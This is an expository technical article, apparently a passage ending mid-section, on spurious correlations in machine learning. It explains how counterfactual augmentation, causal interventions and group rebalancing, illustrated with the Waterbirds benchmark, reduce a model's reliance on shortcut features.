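# Counterfactual and targeted data augmentation against spurious correlations

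## What a spurious correlation is and how changing the data can break it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer (the label) that holds in the data a model learns from but can fail where people use the model. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier that detects grass will label most of them correctly but miss a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and another from medicine. A pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

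Grass is a spurious feature here, and it becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it. The cow's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds wherever the model has to work. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the pixels alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with birds. The scenery is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their characteristics, but if the task is to sort the same pictures by habitat, the scenery is core and the bird is spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Under causal definitions, a feature is spurious if changing it would not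 change the label.

Text datasets also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions for the standard datasets often used words like "never" and "nobody", so a model can guess "contradiction" from those words without comparing the sentences. Larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies in which larger language models were at least as prone to shortcuts as small ones, and in several cases more prone. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 spurious patterns on 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best model often relied on the misleading cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents can learn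 to call a tool because a certain cue is present rather than because the task needs the tool.

### A thousand birds

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of the photographs in each class show the bird against the matching background, water or land. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, which here is the background, so this dataset has four groups.

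| Group | Images | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% |

The rule "water in the picture means waterbird" is right on 950 of the 1,000 images, an average accuracy of 95%. It is wrong on every image in the two small groups, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does worst) is 0%.

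Now compare a rule that looks only at the bird. Birds can be hard to identify, so suppose this rule is right 90% of the time in every group. Its average accuracy is 90% and so is its worst-group accuracy. Almost anyone who wanted a bird classifier would choose it over the background rule, but standard training would not. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, adjusts the model to minimize its average error on the training data:

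minimize (1/n) · Σ loss(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th of n examples and yᵢ its label. Each small group supplies 2.5% of that sum. An error rate of 5% beats an error rate of 10%, and it makes no difference to the sum that all of the 5% falls on the same two kinds of bird.

The Waterbirds benchmark, used in many of this field's experiments, has the same form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, with ocean or lake for water and forest for land. The training set has 4,795 images, and 95% of each class is on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. Unlike in the invented set, the classes are unequal, with roughly three landbirds to every waterbird. After standard training, a ResNet-50,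 a common image network, reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group.

That 60% is well above zero, so the network had learned something about birds as well as backgrounds. But it had also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. In a follow-up study, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued that networks with enough capacity to fit every training example can use the background for the large groups and memorize the few exceptions. Memorizing those 56 images doesn't help the network classify new images of waterbirds on land, so a perfect training score on a rare group is weak evidence that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

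### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more photographs from the same source doesn't break the correlation, because the large groups grow along with the small ones. A set of 100,000 images would have 2,500 waterbirds on land and 47,500 on water, and the background would still match the bird 95% of the time.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives what a simplified linear model would learn from unlimited data when the core feature and each spurious feature independently point to the right label or the wrong one. If the model is fitted by logistic regression, a feature that points to the right label with probability p adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the score for the class it points to. In the example of the thousand birds, the bird is right 90% of the time and contributes log 9, or about 2.2, while the background is right 95% of the time and contributes log 19, or about 2.9. The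 model therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, and it labels every waterbird on land a landbird. Sampling error can't explain this, since the derivation assumes unlimited data. If the bird were right 99% of the time, it would contribute about 4.6 and the model would follow it instead, although the background would keep its full weight. How much harm a shortcut does depends on how reliable it is compared with the core feature, and collecting more images of the same kind does not change that.

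Deep networks are not linear models, but the evidence on them is similar. Geirhos and colleagues observed that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves that, in regression, there is a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test error, so using the feature can improve predictions on new data from the same distribution. A test set split off at random from the training data will therefore tend to favor a model that uses the shortcut.

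Whether larger models do better on the worst group depends on the mix of training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues ran simulations with 3,000 training points, giving the small groups extra weight. When 90% of the points followed the spurious correlation, the largest models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, while the best smaller model got 28.5% wrong. When the groups were equal in size, still with 3,000 points in total, large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

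### Two kinds of edit

One way to change the mix is to edit the examples. A label-flipping edit changes the core content just enough to make a different label correct, and leaves the rest alone. A label-preserving edit changes a suspected spurious feature without changing the correct label.

For text, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite sentiment applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, a scene that had been among the "worst" in any sports movie became one of the "wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. The dataset now contains a negative and a positive review of the same sports movie, so within this pair the genre no longer predicts the sentiment. Researchers call the result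 counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe an earlier label-preserving edit, in which a program swaps gendered words. For a sentence about a doctor who is running because "he is late", the program creates a copy that changes only "he" to "she". Any label unrelated to gender stays correct.

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) made both kinds of edit to images, using marks people had drawn around the object. For the label-flipping edit, they removed the object, filled the hole to match its surroundings and trained the model not to assign the picture to its original class. For the label-preserving edit, they kept the object and scrambled or replaced the background.

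Both label-preserving and label-flipping edits can remove the correlation from the thousand bird images. Suppose an editor adds one label-preserving copy of every image, with the bird moved to the opposite background. The 475 waterbirds on water yield 475 new waterbirds on land, which join the 25 already there, and each of the four groups ends up with 500 images. If the editor instead adds one label-flipping copy of every image, each copy keeps the background but replaces the bird with one of the other class. The 475 waterbirds on water then yield 475 new landbirds on water, and each group again ends up with 500 images. In both cases, the background rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is chance level.

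The two edits require different knowledge. Moving the bird to a new background works only if someone already suspects the background. If the waterbird pictures also have a blue cast from one photographer's camera, and the cast stays on the bird after the move, it still predicts the label. Replacing the bird requires knowing what distinguishes a waterbird from other birds, but it breaks the link between the label and everything the editor leaves unchanged, including a color cast that nobody noticed, provided the new bird has the cast too.

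Papers use the word "counterfactual" for both kinds of edit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses it for an edit that flips the label, while *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) uses it for one that changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) applies it to both, and Chang and colleagues call the first kind "counterfactual" and the second "factual". A claim that "counterfactual augmentation" works or fails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edit the experimenters made.

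### Measuring whether a model still uses the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy is the most common measure. A model cannot make up for failure on a rare group with success on a common one. The measure requires test images labeled by background as well as by bird, and rare groups large enough to measure reliably. In a group of 25 images, a single mistake changes accuracy by 4 percentage points. For this reason, the Waterbirds validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Its creators weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, so that average accuracy still describes data like the training data.

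A second approach tests the model on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. Chang and colleagues tested their standard model on images in which each object appears on a background from another class. The model scored 82.0% on the original images and 47.5% on these.

Both kinds of edit can be used for testing as well as training. Feder and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that flips the true label and check that the prediction changes too. It is worth running both, because a model that made the same prediction for every input would pass every invariance test. Comparing a model's predictions on an original and its edited copy can also reveal reliance on a spurious correlation that is not apparent from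 ordinary accuracy. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the diagnosis was correlated with the view from which the X-ray was taken. As that correlation grew stronger, performance on the original images declined gradually, while performance on copies with the view changed fell toward chance.

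One remedy can also give higher accuracy than another but reduce reliance on the shortcut less. On Chang and colleagues' mismatched images, scrambling the background during training gave 53.3% accuracy, and removing the object gave 50.0%. The experimenters then measured how much a new background raised the predicted probability of the class that background came from. The increase was 10.1 percentage points for the standard model, 9.2 after scrambling and 7.4 after removal, so removal reduced reliance on the background more. Chang and colleagues think scrambling also helped the network recognize the objects themselves by showing it more pictures of them. Higher accuracy on a hard test set therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

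### The families of remedy

The benchmark study *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) separates remedies that change the data from those that change the model. The simplest change to the data is rebalancing, which drops, repeats or reweights existing examples until the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. People can also write label-flipping edits by hand, as Kaushik and colleagues' workers did. Language models can write them much more cheaply, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) adds several automatic judges to check them. For images, software can randomize the style or the background. Targeted augmentation randomizes only chosen spurious features and keeps those that carry useful information. Image generators can produce new examples of rare groups,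 such as waterbirds in a forest. Developers of language models can add synthetic examples in which a false cue no longer predicts the right answer, both when fine-tuning and when training reward models, which learn from preference judgments to score a model's answers. Generic augmentation, such as random crops and color shifts, does not target a particular shortcut, but it can still change which features a model relies on.

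## Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Moving a bird to a new background breaks a correlation in the data. Causal inference, the study of distinguishing causes from associations, explains why this works and what conditions the edit must meet.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the bird photographs, suppose that the place where the photographer stood determines the scenery and influences which species turns up, making it a common cause of both. The species determines the bird's shape and plumage, and the scenery and the bird determine the pixels. No arrow connects the scenery to the species, but the two are correlated because both depend on the place. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) draws this graph for cows and camels, with the country as the common cause. A photographer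 in Switzerland is more likely to find a cow than a camel, and a pasture than a desert. A model that predicts the animal from the pixels can exploit the path from the scenery back to the country and on to the animal, which causal researchers call a back-door path.

Other causal graphs produce the same kind of correlation. In Colored MNIST, a common test set of handwritten digits, the label is a cause of the color. The experimenters labeled each digit mostly by its shape, then made it red or green mostly according to the label. Selection can also create a correlation without any common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in the dataset.

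An intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this removes every arrow into the variable and leaves the other arrows in place. Among the thousand birds, 95% of the pictures with water show a waterbird. If someone picked birds at random, carried them to the water and photographed them there, half of the pictures would show a waterbird. In causal notation, P(waterbird | water) is 0.95, but P(waterbird | do(water)) is 0.5.

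Nobody can carry thousands of cows into the desert, but an edit to the finished picture may produce the same data. Ilse and colleagues give the condition as an equation. If f is the process that turns scenery s and animal a into a picture, an edit simulates an intervention on the scenery when

edit(f(s, a)) = f(do(s), a)

Augmentation simulates an intervention only if editing the image gives the same result as changing the scene before taking the picture. A bird pasted onto water without a reflection violates this condition slightly, and one pasted without its feet violates it badly.

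### A coin flip for every background

Suppose an editor pastes each of the 1,000 birds onto water or land, choosing the background by coin flip. Each of the four groups then has about 250 images. The background-only rule is right on about 500 of the 1,000 images, while a rule that uses only the bird is still right on 900. Using the background therefore no longer improves accuracy in standard training.

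Alavi models edits this way, replacing the shortcut's agreement with the label by an independent random sign. In this model, logistic regression gives the randomized shortcut a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other features' weights unchanged, so the background's weight falls from 2.9 to 0 and the bird's stays at 2.2.

Keeping the originals in the training set preserves part of the correlation. If the editor keeps all 1,000 and adds 1,000 copies with coin-flip backgrounds, the background matches the bird in 1,450 of 2,000 images, or 72.5%, and its weight is log(0.725 / 0.275), about 1.0. The bird's weight is 2.2, so the model would still follow the bird when the two conflict. But if the birds' appearance were right only 70% of the time, its weight would be 0.8 and the model would follow the background.

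Choosing the bird by coin flip also removes the correlation, provided the label changes with the bird. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) measure the correlation by mutual information, the amount that one feature reveals about another. In the original bird set, the background supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to name the class. They prove that intervening on the core feature, the spurious features or both reduces the mutual information to zero. An edit that flips the label intervenes on the core feature, while an edit that preserves the label intervenes on a spurious one.

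### Counterfactual invariance

The purpose of such edits is a model whose predictions do not depend on the spurious feature. Veitch and colleagues define this precisely. Let Z be the spurious feature and X(z) the input that would have occurred if Z had been z, with everything else the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f gives the same answer for every such version of the input:

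f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For the birds, the prediction for each individual bird must be the same on water as on land.

Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same photograph, so nobody can check the definition on them directly. Veitch and colleagues asked what an invariant predictor must look like in data where Z is recorded but never changed. The answer depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A film's star rating causes the text of the review, because the reviewer writes to explain the rating, whereas the text of a product review causes its "helpful" votes.

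| Causal structure | Source of the correlation | What must hold for an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | Predictions are independent of Z overall |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause | Predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label |

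The last row also requires the correlation to be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the input carries no further information about the label once Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect are known.

In the thousand-bird example, the species causes the bird's appearance, so the first row applies. The bird-only rule satisfies that row's condition because it labels 90% of waterbirds correctly on either background, but it doesn't satisfy the condition in the second row. It labels 430 of the 500 pictures with water "waterbird" (90% of 475 plus 10% of 25), but only 70 of the 500 with land. A training penalty that forced these two numbers together would penalize the model even though it ignores the background.

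Veitch and colleagues observed this kind of harm when training BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test, they attached a marker correlated with the review score to the words "the" and "a". Changing the marker changed 1.4% of predictions after training with the penalty that fits the causal structure, and at best 2.8% with the other penalty. In another test, the model predicted whether a product had the "Clothing" tag, and the reviewer's sentiment was the spurious feature. The wrong penalty made this model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did.

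Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it only concerns proportions. Suppose a classifier labels half of all waterbirds correctly only on water and the other half correctly only on land. Its accuracy on waterbirds would be 50% on each background, which would satisfy the condition, yet every prediction would change with the background. Edited pairs avoid this problem because they show the model both versions of the same example, but they are hard to make for some features. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the independence condition to reward models partly because it is very difficult to turn an answer of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50.

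Veitch and colleagues prove that, under conditions close to those in the table, the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training distribution also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor after the spurious correlation changes. This holds as long as the causal relationships and the share of each label stay the same. A predictor that isn't invariant may do better, though. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, although that detail would be useful whether or not the correlation changes.

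### Selecting an augmentation

Ilse and colleagues turn the causal account into a procedure for choosing among ordinary image transformations. The procedure requires training data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each transformation on a list, they train a classifier to recognize the domain from transformed images and measure its accuracy on held-out images. They keep the transformation that lowers this accuracy most, and any statistically tied with it. If the classifier can no longer recognize the domain, the transformation has probably randomized the features that the domain causes.

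They compared training with the selected transformations to standard training and to training with the whole list. PACS, the third dataset below, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and they tested each model on the one style missing from its training data.

| Test accuracy | Standard training | All transformations | Selected transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
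| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 58.8% | 74.9% |

The experimenters had deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the Colored MNIST digits, so a model that used only shape could score at most 75%. A model trained with the selected transformations, changes of hue and position, came within a percentage point of that limit. For PACS, the procedure selected four kinds of color and brightness change. Training with every transformation on the list did worse than standard training on two of the three datasets.

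The procedure checks whether a transformation hides the domain, but not whether it preserves the information needed to predict the label. It would therefore select a transformation that turned every picture black. The procedure works because people have already restricted the list to transformations that seem harmless, and Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that this takes prior knowledge.

### When augmentation separates content from style

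Augmentation can also shape what a network learns when it trains without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network receives two randomly edited versions of the same picture and learns to give them similar internal representations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines "content" as whatever the edits always leave unchanged and "style" as whatever they may change. It proves that the learned representation will contain all of the content and none of the style if certain conditions hold. Content and style must determine the picture smoothly and reversibly, every style variable must have some chance of changing, and the changes must range freely over some region of values. Training must also keep the representations of different pictures spread out.

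If the representation depended on style, the two versions of some pictures would get different representations, so training would not have reached its optimum. The spreading requirement excludes the trivial solution of giving every picture the same representation and rewards the network for keeping all the content. Unlike earlier results of this kind, the theorem allows style to depend on content, as scenery depends on species.

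The choice of edits therefore defines what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, with every underlying variable known. When they changed the colors of the object and the lights inside the rendering program, the object class could be predicted perfectly from the representation, a score of 1.00. When they distorted the colors of the finished picture instead, the score was 0.42. With small crops alone, the score was 0.14, but the representation still contained the exact background color. Two crops of one picture share that color, so the network could match them by color without using the object. Crops and color distortion together gave a score of 1.00. Editing pixels is therefore not always equivalent to changing the scene, and an edit that leaves one easy cue in place can keep the core feature out of the representation.

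### The premises, one at a time

Edits simulate an intervention on spurious features only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail. Each edit must change the spurious feature it targets and leave the core feature unchanged. The new value must be independent of the label, and the edits together must cover every spurious feature.

Many popular transformations leave the spurious feature unchanged. Rotating a red digit, for example, leaves it red. CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, keeps the usual combination of digit, ink and background color within each patch. Reddy and colleagues tested it on digits whose shape, ink and background matched 95% of the time in training but had no systematic relationship in the test. Accuracy was 50.1% after standard training and 32.0% with CutMix. They put AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image, in the same causal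 class as CutMix, but it scored 54.1%, so a method's causal class doesn't determine how well it will do. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the edit. Intervening on the digit's shape gave 73.8% when a diffusion model generated the images and 41.0% when an older kind of generator did. Both generators learned from the small part of the training data in which the correlation did not hold, so that part had to be identifiable.

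It is hard to augment data without changing the core features. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, although Ilse and colleagues treat rotation as harmless to digits. Rotating a photograph of a horse preserves its label, but rotation still hurt accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that models normally benefit from animals and people usually being upright. An augmentation can therefore preserve the label without preserving the core features. Damaging those features lowers accuracy and can also add new false cues.

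Even if every edit is correct, the edited attribute can still depend on the label. Suppose an image generator tends toward plausible scenes and puts 70% of birds on their usual background. Every picture is correctly labeled, but the background still predicts the class 70% of the time. Filtering can have the same effect. Suppose fair coin flips choose the backgrounds, and a validator (the person or model that decides whether an edit kept the label) accepts 90% of the birds on their usual background but only 60% of the others. The background then matches the bird in 60% of the accepted pictures. For this reason, Alavi's guarantee for models trained on filtered edits assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on what the original example contained.

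The full guarantee holds only if coverage, the set of shortcuts that the edits randomize, includes every spurious feature. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five spurious and five core dimensions. A model trained with strong noise on all five spurious dimensions matched one that received only the core dimensions. Adding noise to at least three of the five gave lower error than standard training, even when some core dimensions also got noise. Partial coverage can therefore reduce overall error, although error may rise for some groups.

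There is a stronger result for partial coverage in a linear model where a hidden common cause affects both input and outcome. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, random changes to the input that don't affect the true outcome never make the estimate of the input's effect worse. These changes improve the estimate only if they vary the input along its spurious features, so small rotations of the birds would not correct for the backgrounds.

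Akbar and colleagues conclude that practitioners can use such augmentation generously. That advice depends on the assumption that the transformations don't affect the outcome. When they do, a generous list of them can hurt performance, as in the drop from 67.1% to 58.8% on PACS. To get more from an augmentation that meets the assumption, they also propose penalizing a model for errors that can be predicted from the random draws, since those draws have no influence on the outcome. The penalty has the same effect as training against the worst changes of that type within a certain range. In simulations, a moderate penalty brought the estimate closer to the true effect than augmentation alone did.

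Augmentation must cover a feature's values as well as the feature itself. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* analyzes a human or machine editor who guesses the most likely circumstances behind an example and edits it accordingly. The task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

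Given a positive review, the editor assumes that a straightforward person liked the product, which is right 90% of the time, and writes a negative version. The model learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. The training data never includes the neutral version, which a sarcastic reviewer would have written after liking the product, so training does not constrain the model's predictions for neutral reviews. The paper proves that edits based on the most likely guess never impose more invariance than the full set of counterfactuals and sometimes impose less. It proposes sampling the circumstances instead, for example by telling some annotators to assume that the reviewer was sarcastic.

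### Why the data alone cannot identify the stable feature

All of this assumes that someone knows which feature is spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm cannot learn this from the training data without further assumptions. Its example has a binary label and two binary features, which in the experiments are a digit's shape and its color.

| Features that match the label | Share of the data |
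|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% |
| Color only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%. Suppose the data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two hospitals or two years, and nobody recorded which example came from which. Shape could be the stable feature, matching 75% of the time in both environments, while color matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or color could be stable at 85%, while shape matches 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both possibilities produce exactly the table above. More data would only give more precise estimates of the same four numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled dataset with a spurious correlation could also have come from environments in which different features are stable.

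They then built both versions and tested models on images where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. One method, environment inference (EIIL), tries to reconstruct the environments from the behavior of an initial, biased model. Another, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is given the true environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

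| Test accuracy | Knows the environments | Shape is stable | Color is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference assumes that the initial model relies on the spurious feature. This was true on the usual version of the benchmark, where shape is stable, so the method seemed to solve the problem. When the easier feature was the stable one, the assumption was false and the method discarded the feature it should have kept.

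Telling the stable feature from the spurious one requires information beyond the inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues use details that often accompany data, such as the time or location of a recording, to divide the examples into environments in which the spurious correlation differs. Edits supply another kind of information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that choosing transformations with the intention of preserving meaning is arguably a weak form of supervision, and in this example the model's accuracy depends on that choice. Someone who recolors the digits at random is asserting that color does not matter. If shape is the stable feature, the resulting model will be right 75% of the time in every environment. But if color is the stable feature, the model can still use only shape, and it will be right just 10% of the time in an environment where shape matches the label that often.

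## Rebalancing the examples already collected

Most datasets already contain a few examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. Rebalancing gives these examples more influence in training instead of creating new ones through edits.

### Three ways to balance the groups

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Of the thousand birds, it keeps 25 from each group, or 100 in all. Oversampling keeps every image but draws the rare ones more often during training. Reweighting also keeps every image, and multiplies each one's loss by a weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give the classical weight for an example in group k, where K is the number of groups and nₖ the size of group k:

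weight = 1 / (K · nₖ)

The weights in each group then add up to 1/K, so all groups count equally. With four groups of birds, an image from a group of 475 gets a weight of 1/1,900 and an image from a group of 25 gets 1/100, 19 times as much. As with the edits, the background rule does no better than chance, so minimizing the weighted error favors a rule based on the bird. Oversampling has the same effect on average, because the loss for an image from the smaller group enters the sum 19 times as often.

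Another variant balances the classes instead of the groups, which requires only the class labels. It would not change the set of a thousand birds, because its classes are already equal in size.

### How simple balancing compares with more elaborate methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares balancing with two more complicated methods. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the group weights throughout training, giving more weight to the group with the highest current loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that includes many copies of each example the first misclassified. The assumption is that most of these examples contradict the shortcut.

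They used Waterbirds and three other benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which negation words are correlated with contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The method they call reweighting changes how often training draws an example, so the table lists it as oversampling.

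| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Oversampling classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
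| Oversampling groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3% and subsampling groups averages 82.2%. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because the shortcut there is mild. Negation words appear in only 7% of the sentence pairs, yet subsampling the six groups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples.

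Subsampling classes did worse than standard training on average. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to datasets where a rare group belongs to the larger class. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set by 3.31 to 1, so equalizing the classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data. LaBonte and colleagues found that it helped there. They also found that partly subsampling the larger class and oversampling the smaller one to make up the difference beat all the pure forms of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

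### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on its classifications.

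Weighting the training examples affects which errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all. This tradeoff disappears when a network can fit every training example. Zhai and colleagues study a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. They prove that if the inputs are linearly independent, weighted and unweighted training end at the same model, provided both reach zero error. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. Exactly one of the parameter settings reachable this way fits all the examples. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one, on which standard training, reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They also prove that very wide networks end up almost the same with or without weights.

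Subsampling can still work in such networks because it changes which examples they have to fit. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend toward the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. Among the thousand birds, a model that uses the background has to memorize 50 exceptions, while a model that uses the bird has to memorize the 100 it would otherwise get wrong. Using the background therefore takes less memorization, and giving the exceptions 19 times the weight doesn't change either count. In the subsampled set of 100 images, a model that uses the background still has to memorize 50 exceptions, but one that uses the bird has to memorize only about 10.

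Their experiments on CelebA fit this account. With reweighting, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. A large network trained on a balanced subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although the subsample contained only 3.4% of the images.

Regularization can restore the effect of the weights by preventing a perfect fit. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty must be strong enough to lower training performance substantially, or the model stays close to the unweighted one. Early stopping ends training before the network has memorized the exceptions. It also makes oversampling resemble subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues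 calculate that their best oversampled CelebA model had seen only 44% of the common examples when training stopped. When they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group oversampling and by 1.5 points with group subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first.

### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling a whole training set wastes most of what a network could learn from it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), avoids this by balancing only the data for the final step. It first trains a network on all the data in the standard way. It then discards the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction, and fits a new one on a small set with groups of equal size. In the main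 experiments, this set came from the validation data, and the new layer was the average of ten fits on different balanced subsamples, each with a penalty that encourages the layer to ignore irrelevant features.

The method assumes that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain gray background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on gray. One trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% and 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, but results were similar on other datasets without pretraining. However, in artificial images that paired an easy digit with a hard photograph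 of a car or truck, the core feature could not be recovered well when the digit always matched the label.

| | Worst group, standard | Worst group, DFR | Average, standard | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
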